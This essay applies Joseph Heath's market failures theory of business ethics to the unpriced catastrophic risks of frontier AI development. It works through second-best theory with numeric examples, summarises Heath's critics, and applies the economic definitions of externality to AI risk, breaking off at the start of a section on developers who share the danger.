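# The Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics and the Unpriced Risks of Frontier AI

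## What the market failures approach permits and forbids

The market failures approach is a theory of business ethics that Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has developed over some twenty years. It holds that firms may compete hard for profit but must not create market failures or profit from them, even where the law allows it. The theory bears on whether a company that obeys the law may profit from artificial intelligence (AI) development whose worst risks fall on others. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, deals with willing customers, investors and staff. If its work also carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of vital systems, many of the people who bear that risk have no dealings with the company.

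Heath first set out the theory under its present name in a 2004 book chapter, followed by *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2006). *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2007) addressed the morality of competition. His essay collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) became the standard statement of the theory, and his *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) revised it. Most of his examples are smaller and older problems than AI, such as pollution, adulterated food and misleading advertisements, but the argument behind them is general and rests on a few ideas from economics.

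### The economic terms

A state is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. If one commuter has two umbrellas, another has two coffees, and both would gladly swap, their situation is not yet Pareto efficient, though it may be after the swap. A very unequal state can be Pareto efficient, because the standard is a test for waste, not fairness.

The first welfare theorem connects the standard with markets. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that the outcome of a perfectly competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. If many bakers sell identical loaves to well-informed customers, for example, the price falls until everyone willing to pay what a loaf costs to make has bought one, and no further sale could benefit both sides. The proof needs strong assumptions, which Heath calls the Pareto conditions. *What's the Point of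 Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022), a critical article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, includes among them that transactions cost nothing, that nobody has power over prices and that a market exists for everything people value.

A market failure occurs when competition does not lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome. For example, a market fails when a monopolist keeps the price of a drug far above its cost, so that patients who would have paid a lower but still profitable price go without it.

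Two kinds of market failure matter most for AI: externalities and information asymmetries. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price, such as the smoke a factory sends over its neighbours' houses. Rauterberg, in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, a 2016 review of Heath's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, traces the smoke problem to a gap in property rights: an owner can keep trespassers off her land fairly easily, but can hardly enforce a right to the clean air above it. The factory's goods then sell too cheaply, and too much labour and material goes into making them. The factory would internalize the cost if it had to bear the cost itself and so took it into account in its decisions. An information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something material that the other does not, as when only the seller knows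 that a product is inferior and the buyer pays the price of a sound one.

Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which are gains or losses that reach others only through a change in prices. Endörfer and Larue imagine a grower of red apples who loses her income when blue apples come into fashion. Buyers gain from the lower price of red apples, and the market may remain perfectly efficient. The first welfare theorem allows for such losses but assumes there are no externalities like the smoke. Under Heath's theory, then, a company has reason to restrain itself when it puts bystanders in danger without compensating them, but not when it takes sales from a rival.

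### From prices to a permission

Heath starts from the premise that profit has no moral standing of its own. Rauterberg thinks few economists or corporate lawyers would disagree, since they want managers to serve shareholders because they expect society to benefit. Anyone who defends pursuing profit on these grounds has to show how society benefits, and Heath's explanation is based on prices.

A seller who faces one buyer can hold any price at which both gain, provided the buyer believes the offer is final, and the seller may do best by selling a small quantity at a high price. If a second seller arrives with the same goods, both have stock left at the end of the day at that price. Either can sell the rest by charging a little less, since the extra volume makes up for the lower price, and then the other has to follow. They keep undercutting each other until neither has stock left, which happens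 at the market-clearing price, where the quantity on offer equals the quantity people want to buy. Both sellers now earn less than if they had both kept the price high, which is why Heath describes price competition as a collective action problem that society deliberately leaves unsolved. Under American antitrust law, managers who solve it by agreeing on prices can go to prison.

Other people gain more than the sellers lose, because more mutually beneficial exchanges take place. The resulting prices also reflect how scarce each resource is, and everyone who makes plans, including public bodies, relies on that information. A cartel that props up the price of a good makes it falsely appear that the economy produces too little of it, and so draws resources away from better uses.

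Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts that fix what the firm owes them, and the owners take whatever remains. In ordinary conditions, a manager who maximizes that remainder is competing well. The manager may therefore aim at profit alone without considering the public good, much as a defence lawyer can serve justice by thinking only of the client.

But the permission depends on the link between profit and efficiency. A firm that finds a better process uses fewer resources to make the same product. If it dumps its waste in a river instead, it uses as many resources as before and shifts part of its costs to the people downstream. The firm may make the same profit either way. In the second case, the profit comes from a market failure and doesn't indicate a benefit to society, so the reason for letting the firm pursue it no longer applies.

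Losing a permission seems to amount to a prohibition because the permission was to do harm. Taking a rival's customers harms the rival, and everyday morality would normally count that against the person who did it. Heath broadly accepts the view of Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher who wrote on the ethics of adversaries, that such harm remains a wrong but is outweighed by the benefits of the competition as a whole. Without those benefits, the harm is no longer justified.

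Heath calls the acceptable ways to win "preferred competitive strategies": lower prices, better quality and innovation. He chooses these because they are the only ways firms could compete if competition were perfect. In *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, Moriarty (2019, *Journal of Business Ethics*) points out that this is not quite right, because the textbook model assumes identical products and so leaves no room for competing on quality. The mistake does little damage to the theory, but it suggests that Heath cannot derive duties from the model alone and also relies on a judgment about what competition is for.

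The philosopher David Gauthier drew a far more permissive conclusion from the same economics. He argued in a 1982 article that moral constraint in a perfectly competitive market would be pointless and even harmful, since self-interest already produces the best joint result. Heath replies that no real economy meets the conditions for perfect competition. He cites Arrow, co-author of the proof, who wrote in 1973 that the efficiency case for maximizing profit fails when those conditions aren't met. Arrow named externalities and unequal information as cases that call for some idea of social responsibility.

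Christopher McMahon had the core of the idea before Heath. His 1981 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *Morality and the Invisible Hand*, describes an "implicit morality of the market" that consists of "efficiency imperatives", rules of conduct that follow from the conditions an efficient market has to meet. Because one condition is full information, a trader must not lie about the quality of goods or use deceptive packaging, and must also correct the other party's mistaken beliefs about the goods. Heath's 2006 article does not cite McMahon, but his later book does. Moriarty argues that the two theories are fundamentally the same. One difference may remain. McMahon lets principles of common morality, such as doing no harm, override the efficiency imperatives in some cases. Heath calls those imperatives "pretty much all there is to business ethics" in market dealings, without explaining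 the qualification. If a developer's product may endanger strangers, McMahon could object to the danger directly, as harm, whereas Heath has to show that it is a cost the price leaves out.

Two better-known theories would settle the developer's case more directly. On the shareholder view, which most people associate with Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, managers should maximize returns to owners within the law, so a developer that breaks no law does nothing wrong by keeping its profits. On the stakeholder view, which goes back to R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), managers should balance the interests of everyone the firm affects, including employees, suppliers, customers and the wider society. A developer would then have to weigh public safety against its investors' returns. Heath agrees with Friedman that managers owe loyalty only to the owners.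 A manager who owed the same loyalty to customers and suppliers could not bargain hard with them, and prices would not function properly without hard bargaining. But Heath disagrees with Friedman about the means managers may use, because he holds that when a strategy is profitable due to a market failure, the owners' interest in it no longer counts as a reason to adopt it.

### What the law leaves open

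Governments already forbid many ways of profiting from market failure, but Heath argues that obeying the law is not enough. He calls the law "a blunt instrument" and describes several ways in which a harmful strategy can stay legal. Legislators may not have banned it yet. A ban may be too hard to word, since a law on truth in advertising can catch an outright lie, but hardly a label that presents a food as newly fat-free when it never contained fat. Or a ban may do more harm than good. Moriarty quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which Heath warns that the losses from using legal machinery can easily outweigh the gains, and gives the example of a rule against marketing to children, which might be impossible to write into law or to enforce.

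Some rules carry penalties so light that breaking them is profitable. Heath asks managers to comply anyway, with the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. He wants them to treat regulations as moral constraints and not merely as incentives, which means not regarding a fine as a fee for breaking the rule.

Managers also know things that regulators do not, and a duty on managers can cover conduct that no statute could describe in advance. An official can see from a company's accounts that its costs have fallen, but the people who made the change often know best whether the firm found a better method or shifted the costs onto somebody else. Heath mentions this gap in knowledge only in passing, but it deserves more weight in a technical field such as AI, where outsiders may have little information beyond what the developer tells them.

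The market failures approach generates many beyond-compliance duties, which are moral duties that require more of a firm than the law does. But it does not treat all lawful profit as suspect. A critic has to identify a market failure and show that the profit depends on it. In Heath's view, a firm that bears its own costs, conceals nothing material and wins by making a better product has done nothing wrong, however much it earns. The absence of a law against a frontier AI developer's conduct therefore does not settle whether that conduct is right or wrong.

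### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Adversarial ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with competitive roles, such as those in sport, law courts and markets. The golden rule is a poor guide in these roles. A footballer about to score should not stop to wonder how he would feel in the other team's place, and a petrol station owner thinking of cutting her prices should not stop to wonder how she would feel in her competitors' place. Heath exempts competitors only from specific moral requirements, and he uses sport to work out how far the exemptions extend, because games have unusually explicit rules and adults take trouble to explain good sportsmanship to children.

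Heath uses running as his first example. If someone called a race without notice, the most gifted runner would probably win. If the organizers announce it in advance, less gifted runners can improve their chances by training, so the gifted have to train too. When all of them train equally, the most gifted still wins, and everyone has worked much harder for the same result. For the runners, this extra effort is wasted, and it escalates because when everyone practices three hours a day, someone has a reason to practice four. Heath recalls the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British student athletes tacitly agree to limit practice until an outsider ignores the agreement, and audiences side with the outsider. Heath thinks the waste is worthwhile because spectators get to watch people push the limits of what a human being can do.

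Steroids create the same competitive pressure as training, because once one athlete takes them, the others must take them or lose. But training usually improves athletes' health, while steroids damage it badly in the long run. Heath's third case is the 1994 attack on the American figure skater Nancy Kerrigan, in which an assailant with ties to the circle of her rival Tonya Harding struck her on the leg. Disabling a rival is also a way to win, but it doesn't improve anyone's skating.

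Heath concludes from these cases that competition is healthy only when its benefits to outsiders outweigh its burdens on the competitors. He looks at whether the rules confine people to strategies that benefit others, rather than at the competitors' motives, because a runner who trains and a runner who takes drugs both want to win.

In sport, the harm from competition falls mostly on the competitors. In business it can also fall on outsiders, including the consumers who are supposed to benefit. In Hungary in 1994, soon after food production was privatized, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to paprika. Producers were mixing in ground-up old paint, much of which contained lead, to improve the colour. Buyers could not tell, and producers who left the paint out risked losing their place in the market, so the practice spread until officials had to remove all the paprika in the country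 from the shelves and destroy it.

Heath's test compares the benefits to outsiders with the competitors' losses. To cover such a case, it needs a small extension, which is to subtract any harm to outsiders from the benefits before making the comparison. The result is obvious for paprika but less so for AI, because competition between developers may bring outsiders large benefits as well as large risks, and a verdict requires some estimate of both.

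The 2007 article ends with five rules for business. Firms must not exploit market failure or cheat. They must not game the rules, meaning use tactics that are technically legal but against the rules' purpose. Heath's examples are an athlete without asthma who takes asthma medicine to breathe better and, in business, creative accounting. Firms must not respond in kind when a rival plays dirty, though competitive pressure may sometimes excuse a lapse. Finally, they must not oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure, a rule that, unlike the other four, has no counterpart in sport. Heath presents the rules as an ideal and concedes that they are extremely demanding, and that competition would probably prevent any corporation from respecting all of them in the near term.

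### The duties in 2014 and 2023

The 2014 book gives managers ten specific imperatives, which Blunden (2022) reproduces in full in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. *Ethics for Capitalists* replaces them with four broader obligations, one for each source of market failure that Heath now regards as major. The table sorts the ten imperatives under those four sources, but Heath presents them as a plain list, and one or two could go in another row.

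| Source of failure | Imperatives of 2014 | Obligations of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Compete on price and quality alone; put up no barriers to entry; do not subsidize one product from another to eliminate a competitor; seek no tariffs or other protection; take price levels as given | Avoid collusion, price fixing and other anti-competitive practices; show restraint where the firm has market power |
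| Externalities | Keep negative externalities to a minimum | Produce no negative externalities, or at least minimize them |
| Information asymmetry | Narrow the gap in knowledge between firm and customers | Neither create nor exploit such a gap |
| Costs of contracting | Do not treat customers or other firms opportunistically | Avoid conduct that makes contracts costlier, even where it is legal |
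| No matching source | Take no advantage of diffuse ownership; do not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections | None among the four |

The earlier work concerned the professional duties of managers, while the later book addresses anyone who acts in a capitalist economy. The book also states outright that market actors may, without reservation, decide in their own interest how much to produce or buy, what price to charge or pay, and whether to shift the supply curve, for instance by producing more efficiently.

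Some of the duties have become milder. Firms were once asked to take price levels as given, which meant never using their power over prices, and few firms outside commodity markets could follow that rule. Heath now asks only for restraint. Firms also had a duty to reduce information asymmetry, but now they must only avoid creating or exploiting it. The old wording would plainly have required action from a developer that knows more than its customers about its model's faults. Whether the new wording does so depends largely on whether selling the model without telling customers about those faults counts as exploiting their ignorance.

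Two of the old imperatives have no direct successor among the four. The first forbids managers to take advantage of shareholders who are too many and too scattered to watch them. It probably belongs with the new book's separate treatment of relations inside the firm. The second is the duty not to fight corrective regulation. Heath lists relations between firms and the state among the subjects outside the book's scope, so he seems to have omitted this duty for that reason rather than because he changed his mind.

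*Ethics for Capitalists* also borrows a distinction from just war theory, between the justice of going to war and just conduct within it. Pouryousefi (2023), reviewing the book for *Business Ethics Quarterly*, explains that Heath first asks what justifies a market economy and then how people should behave inside one. Heath seeks a middle course between the view that anything is permitted in business and a morality so strict that it would rule out market exchange. The same distinction separates the question of whether society should leave frontier AI to competing firms from the question of how a firm should behave once society has done so. The duties in the table address the second question.

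Mejia and Mass, who reviewed the book in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, find the new list more reasonable than the old one but still hard to apply. In their view, few managers have the training in economics and moral philosophy to recognize a wrongful market failure, and the advice to show restraint gives little guidance to firms with some power over their prices, which most firms have.

The duty about externalities has changed least and bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Under both versions, firms should minimize negative externalities, but neither version fixes a level. Rauterberg takes the rule on pollution to forbid polluting beyond what is socially desirable, which is much weaker than a ban on all pollution. If the same reading holds for AI, a developer may impose some risk on the public, and how much depends on what it would cost to reduce the risk further and on what the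 public stands to lose.

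## Whether the rules still bind when markets are imperfect

Heath derives his duties from a model of perfect competition whose conditions, as he admits, no real market meets. A result in welfare economics shows that when a market fails to meet one condition, firms do not necessarily improve the outcome by meeting as many of the others as they can. Some critics conclude that Heath's duties do not bind real firms. If they are right, nobody can use the duty to minimize externalities against an AI developer.

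### The theory of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting all the others is generally not the best remaining option. A second departure from the conditions may offset the first, so removing one failure while others remain can lower welfare. Moriarty gives the example of a government that subsidizes gas, oil and coal, which leads people to use too much of them compared with solar power. Adding a subsidy for solar might do more good than ending one of the old subsidies, even though it adds a distortion.

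In a hypothetical market, for example, demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. Each unit costs its producer 20 and does 40 of uncompensated harm to outsiders, so its full cost is 60. Society gains from another unit as long as some buyer values it at more than 60. This holds until 40 units are sold, so the social optimum is 40 units.

Perfectly competitive sellers ignore the harm and push the price down to their own cost of 20, where buyers take 80 units. Buyers gain 3,200 in total (half of 80 × 80), and sellers break even. Outsiders lose 40 per unit, which is also 3,200 in total, so the net benefit is zero.

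A monopolist also ignores the harm, but it has to lower the price of every unit to sell one more. Its extra revenue from another unit is 100 − 2Q, and it stops selling where this equals its unit cost of 20. It therefore sells 40 units at a price of 60. Buyers gain 800, the monopolist earns 1,600 and outsiders lose 1,600, which leaves a net benefit of 800, the highest possible at any output. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, and this happens to cancel the overproduction that the unpriced harm would otherwise cause.

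Breaking up the monopoly would therefore destroy a net benefit of 800. If the government corrects only the externality, by charging the monopolist 40 per unit, the monopolist cuts its sales to 20 and the net benefit falls to 600. With both the charge and competition, the market returns to the optimum.

| Market | Units sold | Price | Gain to buyers, sellers and treasury | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
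|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Perfect competition | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Monopoly with a charge of 40 | 20 | 80 | 1,400 | 800 | 600 |
| Perfect competition with a charge of 40 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |

The monopolist's output matches the optimum exactly only because of the numbers chosen. With the same demand and production cost, monopoly does better than competition only if the harm is above 20 per unit. If the harm is above 60 per unit, even the monopolist's 40 units do more harm than good. The theorem therefore implies that nobody can tell whether removing a failure will help without some idea of how large the other failures are. It does not show that monopoly is better in general.

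These sums also use a looser standard than Pareto efficiency, because they set one person's gain against another's loss. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do pay. Moriarty shows that Heath and McMahon both shift to this standard when they discuss the second best. They can hardly avoid it, since almost any change in a real economy makes somebody worse off, so almost every actual state of affairs is already Pareto-efficient. Heath grants that true Pareto improvements are "few and far between". The looser standard matters to the people at risk because the monopoly in the example reaches the social optimum while outsiders bear an uncompensated loss of 1,600.

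### Rivalry in a concentrated AI industry

Suppose frontier AI resembles the invented market, with a few developers who have some power over their prices and who all impose an unpriced risk on the public. More competition would then give customers cheaper and better services, but it might also raise the risk. In the example, the extra harm outweighs the extra benefit once the harm exceeds 20 per unit. The comparison is harder for AI because the risk probably depends less on how much developers sell than on how fast they release more capable models and how carefully they test them first. If rivals push each other to release earlier, a merger or a barrier to entry could make the public safer.

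Heath's duties not to collude and not to keep competitors out would then lose some of their support. A developer could argue that an agreement among rivals to release models more slowly would do more good than harm, and the theory of the second best allows that argument. It would be harder for a developer to claim that its market power alone protects the public, because the monopolist in the example limits the harm by accident, only by selling less, and has no reason to make any unit safer.

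Suppose that a safeguard costing 10 per unit would prevent the whole harm of 40. A monopolist interested only in profit would not install it, because its profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,225. If it did install the safeguard, it would sell 35 units instead of 40, and the net benefit would rise from 800 to about 1,840. If competitive sellers all installed it, the net benefit would rise from zero to 2,450. The safeguard therefore helps under either market structure, while the charge of 40 helps under competition but does damage under monopoly. So it matters how a firm minimizes an externality. Testing a model before release, or guarding it against theft, works more like the safeguard, while raising the price to sell less works more like the charge.

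### Whether the duties lose their basis

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that it is impossible to draw any substantive ethical guidelines for real managers from Heath's theory. His premises are that the conditions of perfect competition do not hold and that, in their absence, firms don't reach the most efficient result by satisfying as many of the remaining conditions as possible. These premises don't support so strong a conclusion. The second-best theorem removes the guarantee that meeting more conditions brings more efficiency, but people can still compare the likely results in a particular market, as in the sums above.

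Moriarty puts the objection more carefully. On Heath's account, firms should follow the duties because doing so produces efficient outcomes. In an imperfect market it may not, and then that reason is gone. McMahon had already accepted this about his own version of the theory, which he called an "ideal" theory with "only indirect relevance" to most actual business. Moriarty agrees that an ideal can be useful as a long-term target, but he thinks this one is too remote. John Rawls's theory of justice, the usual model for such work, assumes conditions that a society might achieve, while the market ideal assumes perfect information and the frictionless movement of labour and capital, which are impossible.

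Safarlou (2021) argues in *How (Not) to Connect Ethics and Economics* that moral actions must be voluntarily chosen, and that nobody can choose to bring about the conditions of perfect competition. This objection counts against Heath's old rule that firms should take prices as given. It counts much less against the duty to minimize externalities, because a factory can fit a filter to its chimney whether or not its market is competitive.

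Heath anticipated the second-best problem in his 2014 book, where he concedes that the welfare theorem yields no moral conclusions for real markets. He instead offers what he calls a "bottom-up" justification. He argues that every voluntary exchange makes both parties better off, and that markets have been valuable because of these small gains, even though they have never reached an optimum. Heath also asks firms to think of themselves as custodians of resources that exist to satisfy human needs. A firm is a poor custodian if it imposes losses on the economy as a whole. The conditions of perfect competition then serve as rules of thumb for spotting gains that are probably illegitimate. Proving that the gains from a particular practice are illegitimate requires studying the market concerned.

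Moriarty shows that the appeal to individual exchanges fails. When two producers secretly agree on a high price, both gain, and so does everyone who still buys, since a buyer who expected no gain would not have bought. Even a fraud may leave its victim better off if the victim was confused about his own interests. Heath could reply that such practices harm society as a whole, but then he has to compare outcomes for the whole economy, and he faces the second-best problem again.

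Externalities raise a further difficulty for this appeal. An exchange that benefits the buyer and the seller is a Pareto improvement only if it harms nobody else. In the competitive market described above, each of the last 40 units brings its buyer a gain of less than 40 and costs outsiders 40. These trades are voluntary, yet together they cancel the entire net benefit of the first 40 units. To justify the duty about externalities, Heath has to rely on custodianship, which does count losses to the rest of the economy.

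The claim that the duties are heuristics is more promising. Moriarty considers one reading of it, that firms usually bring about better results by following the duties than by following any other set of rules, even if the duties lead to worse results in some cases. He finds no evidence for this in Heath's book and thinks only empirical research could provide it, rule by rule and perhaps industry by industry. He thinks research might well support a rule against collusion or false advertising, but perhaps not one that eliminated every information asymmetry. Investment analysts and pharmaceutical companies profit from discovering valuable information, and they would have little reason to look for it if they had to disclose it before every trade.

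It is fair to ask for evidence, but that request applies equally to the permission to seek profit, which depends on the same social benefits as the duties. If the welfare theorem is too remote from real markets to support the duties, it is too remote to support the permission. A developer therefore cannot use the theory of the second best to escape the duties while keeping the permission. The developer could defend the permission by citing the record of real markets, but that record also contains evidence about pollution, fraud and cartels.

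Some writers on economics doubt that the model of perfect competition explains why markets succeed. *The failure of market failure*, an essay in Prospect, argues that the doctrine of market failure rests on a misunderstanding of that success. The policy paper *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* treats some of what welfare economists call distortions as desirable forces that drive growth. On this view, the temporary market power of a successful innovator may not be a failure. That would weaken the duties about market power, perhaps especially in a field as inventive as AI, but it would not excuse harm to outsiders that the innovator could prevent.

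Moriarty ends with two possible repairs. Heath could tell firms to do whatever produces efficient outcomes, treating his duties as placeholders until research finds better rules. That would preserve the theory's justification but give up its distinctive content. Or he could tell firms to follow the duties whatever the outcome, but then efficiency would no longer justify them. Heath's own remarks suggest a version of the first repair. Smith, in *Efficiency and Ethically Responsible Management* (2016), cites a passage in which Heath says that the principles need refining for each market, with attention to imperfections that may offset one another. On that reading, the duties are presumptions that a firm should follow unless somebody can show, as in the monopoly example, that a particular market failure is limiting a worse one. Heath's reply succeeds to that extent, but he can no longer derive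 the duties directly from the model.

### What a firm would have to know

Endörfer and Larue present Heath with a dilemma about what his duties require of managers. Suppose first that firms have to aim at the efficient outcome. A firm can lower its costs by dumping toxic waste in a river, and its customers live downstream. The efficient amount of pollution may be more than zero, because the same customers also benefit from cheaper goods. To find that amount, the firm would need to know exactly how much pollution its customers would accept and at what price. Only a perfectly competitive market in pollution would reveal that price, so the duty requires knowledge that nobody in an imperfect market has.

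If Heath instead gives up the efficient outcome and requires only that trades benefit both sides, his standard is too weak. A monopolist who charges more than the market-clearing price still sells only to people who gain from buying, so the standard would not justify the rule against exploiting market power. It also would not protect third parties from severe harm.

Endörfer and Larue also doubt that ethics can take over where regulation fails. Some failures occur because well-meaning firms lack the information to avoid them, and moral rules can't supply it. Others occur because firms refuse to behave well, and such firms will ignore moral rules too. Moral rules would therefore help only with firms that would behave well if they knew the rules. But a duty does not lapse because some people ignore it. Endörfer and Larue reply that Heath's duties have no force where even full compliance would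 fall short of the optimum. Their reply treats every result below the optimum as equally bad. In the safeguard example, the monopolist who installs it misses the best possible outcome of 2,450 but still more than doubles the net benefit.

Heath also responds to the problem of knowledge by arguing that managers should pursue efficiency only indirectly, by following the rules. A single business decision is unlikely to improve the economy's efficiency in any way a manager could measure. Smith accepts this for everyday decisions but argues that managers can't apply the rules well unless they also understand and value the rules' purpose. A rule may be vague, like the duty to "minimize" externalities, which doesn't specify a level. Rules may conflict, as when a firm can compete on price only by leaving more of its costs to others. Or the rules may not cover the case. For example, hospitals and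 doctors in the United States have withheld patient records from one another, believing that this helps them compete on price and quality, although sharing the records would benefit patients and lower costs.

In such cases, Smith wants managers to ask whether a transaction leaves the people it closely affects better or worse off. That question is much easier to answer than the question of what would be efficient for the whole economy. He adds that managers who see the rules as mere rules will find excuses to break them when the profits are tempting. His position avoids the worst of the dilemma, but his examples mostly involve customers and patients, whose interests a firm can learn about by dealing with them. The people who bear a frontier AI developer's risk are mostly strangers to it, and the developer can't observe most of the harm before it is too late.

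Heath's 2023 book lowers the demands on managers but does not solve this problem. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, report that Heath thinks his account applies best to commodity markets. Unlike a wheat farmer, who has no influence on the price of wheat and sells a product that buyers understand well, a frontier AI developer has some control over its prices and sells a product that even its own engineers do not fully understand.

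### Whether large harms escape the objections

Endörfer and Larue want to keep Heath's theory. They propose that firms make mutually beneficial trades but not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This limit applies to failures that a firm knows about or should have known about. Some harm remains acceptable. For example, workers might reasonably put up with a non-threatening level of air pollution if the local steel mill gives them good jobs, whether or not that level is efficient. The test is whether each person could accept the burdens in view of the benefits, and a manager can form a view on this without perfect prices.

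The size of the harm also matters to the second-best problem. If the harm in the monopolist example were 12 per unit instead of 40, the safeguard would still cost less than the harm it prevents. But installing it would lower the net benefit from 1,920 to about 1,840, because the monopolist already sells too little and would then sell even less. Once the harm is above about 14, the safeguard raises the net benefit. Market power can therefore make an otherwise worthwhile safeguard reduce the net benefit only when the harm is not much larger than the cost of preventing it.

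A manager also needs to know less when the harm is large. The manager in the river example had to find the exact level of pollution at which costs and benefits balance. A manager considering a safeguard that costs 10 needs to know only that the harm is well above 14, and would make the same decision whether it was 20 or 100.

Whether catastrophic risk from AI counts as a large harm in this sense depends on its expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The harm would be enormous, but experts disagree widely about the probability, so a developer who considers a catastrophe almost impossible could claim that the expected harm is small. The harm is foreseeable in the sense that developers know it is possible, but they have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate its probability.

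The objections are therefore stronger against some precautions than others. If a security measure costs little and would remove even a modest part of the risk, its benefits may exceed its costs on any reasonable estimate of the probability. Neither the second-best theorem nor ignorance of the exact figures then gives the developer much of an excuse for omitting it. Delaying a useful model by a year is costly, and whether the benefits exceed that cost depends far more on the disputed probability and on what rivals would do in the meantime. Heath's duty gives the developer a reason to consider the delay but does not settle whether it is required.

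## How to decide whether catastrophic AI risk is an externality

Heath's duty to minimize negative externalities covers catastrophic risk from AI only if that risk is an externality. Economists have long disagreed about what the term covers, though mass death among people who never dealt with the developer seems an obvious case. Arrow (1969) complained in *The Organization of Economic Activity* that he could find no clear general definition in the literature. In *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, a history of the concept, Berta (2017) finds that Arrow's own definition left some ambiguities. Catastrophic risk is also an unusual candidate because it threatens the developer's own staff and may never result in harm.

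We can first set aside losses that reach people only through prices. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey the costs that AI may impose on others. They do not count replacing workers with AI as an externality in itself, but they argue that its wider effects, such as lost tax revenue, may be externalities. A translator who loses clients to cheaper software is in much the same position as the grower of red apples, because buyers gain what she loses. We cannot set aside a death in a pandemic caused by a pathogen that terrorists designed with an AI model, because no buyer gains what the victim lost.

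### Four tests from economics

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also includes gains and losses to everyone else. Investors look only at the private product, so they invest too much in an activity when its last unit imposes a loss on other people that the investors don't pay for.

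Suppose a developer could test a model for another month before releasing it. The developer would bear the whole cost of the delay, while other people would get nearly all of the safety benefit. If it considers only its profit, it will stop testing too early. On Pigou's approach, an externality exists whenever a developer pays less than the full expected cost of the last bit of risk it adds. The law may already make it pay part of that cost, in which case only the rest is external.

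Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists who followed Pigou asked only how to restrain the person causing the harm. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door. Silencing the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase thought we should avoid the more serious harm. Restraining an AI developer also harms people, including those who would have benefited from its model.

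Coase also showed that the two sides could sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose a cattle-raiser's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he forgoes that payment if he keeps the third. Either way, he takes the damage into account and keeps the same number of cattle.

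This works only if bargaining costs nothing, but as Coase notes, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $1 billion and each of the world's 8 billion people would be willing to pay $1 for it. A deal could benefit everyone, but collecting the money might well cost more than $1 per person, and each person would do better to let the others pay.

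Coase accepts that doing nothing about a harm is sometimes best, because every remedy has costs. A developer could therefore argue that having no deal with the public is efficient if a deal would cost more than it is worth. But the developer can install the safeguard without negotiating with anybody. Arrow suggests that ethical codes may exist partly to make up for market failures in this way, since trust and good conduct save people the cost of arranging guarantees. Heath's duties could also make up for market failures in this way.

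In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) call an externality Pareto-relevant if some change in the activity could make the affected people better off without making the person responsible worse off, once any payments between them are counted. The $1 billion safeguard is such a change. If everyone paid 50 cents for it, the developer would receive $4 billion, and everyone would get the extra safety for less than it was worth to them.

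Suppose that a further safeguard would cost $20 billion and that people would pay only $8 billion for it in total. The risk it would remove still falls on them, but it is Pareto-irrelevant because they would not pay enough to cover the developer's cost. *Anatomy of Market Failure II*, a Knowledge Problem essay on the 1962 paper, holds that only Pareto-relevant externalities should matter for policy. The distinction also gives Heath's vague word "minimize" a definite meaning. A firm should keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth to the people it protects.

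Arrow treats externalities as missing markets. In his model, each effect one person has on another counts as a separate commodity, which could in principle have its own price. If competitive markets existed for all these commodities, the outcome would be Pareto-efficient. For AI, the commodity would be one person's exposure to one developer's risk, and the developer would have to buy the right to expose each person.

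Such markets don't arise, partly because sellers cannot exclude people who don't pay. Arrow's main example is clean air, which nobody can supply to one resident and withhold from her neighbour. Similarly, a developer can't make a model safe only for those who paid for its safety. Another reason is that each commodity would have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would set its price. Arrow describes how the owner of a small plot needed for a large building project can demand the project's entire gain. If releasing a model required everyone's consent, each of 8 billion people could make the same demand.

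Arrow considers externalities only one kind of missing market. Markets for many forms of risk-bearing are also missing, and Berta notes that Arrow never explains what separates the two. Several of the economists whom Berta discusses add that an externality depends on another person's choice, and one of them, James Meade, wrote of "not fully consenting parties". Without this condition, a developer could describe an AI catastrophe as one more uninsurable danger, like an asteroid strike. The condition separates the two cases because the developer chooses how carefully to build, test and guard its model.

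By any of these standards, a developer imposes an external cost if it adds to the risk of mass death without paying for it and the risk is large enough to be worth reducing.

### Developers and customers who share the danger

If a model caused human extinction, the developer's staff, managers and investors would die too. One could argue that they therefore already bear the harm and need no moral duty to make them careful.

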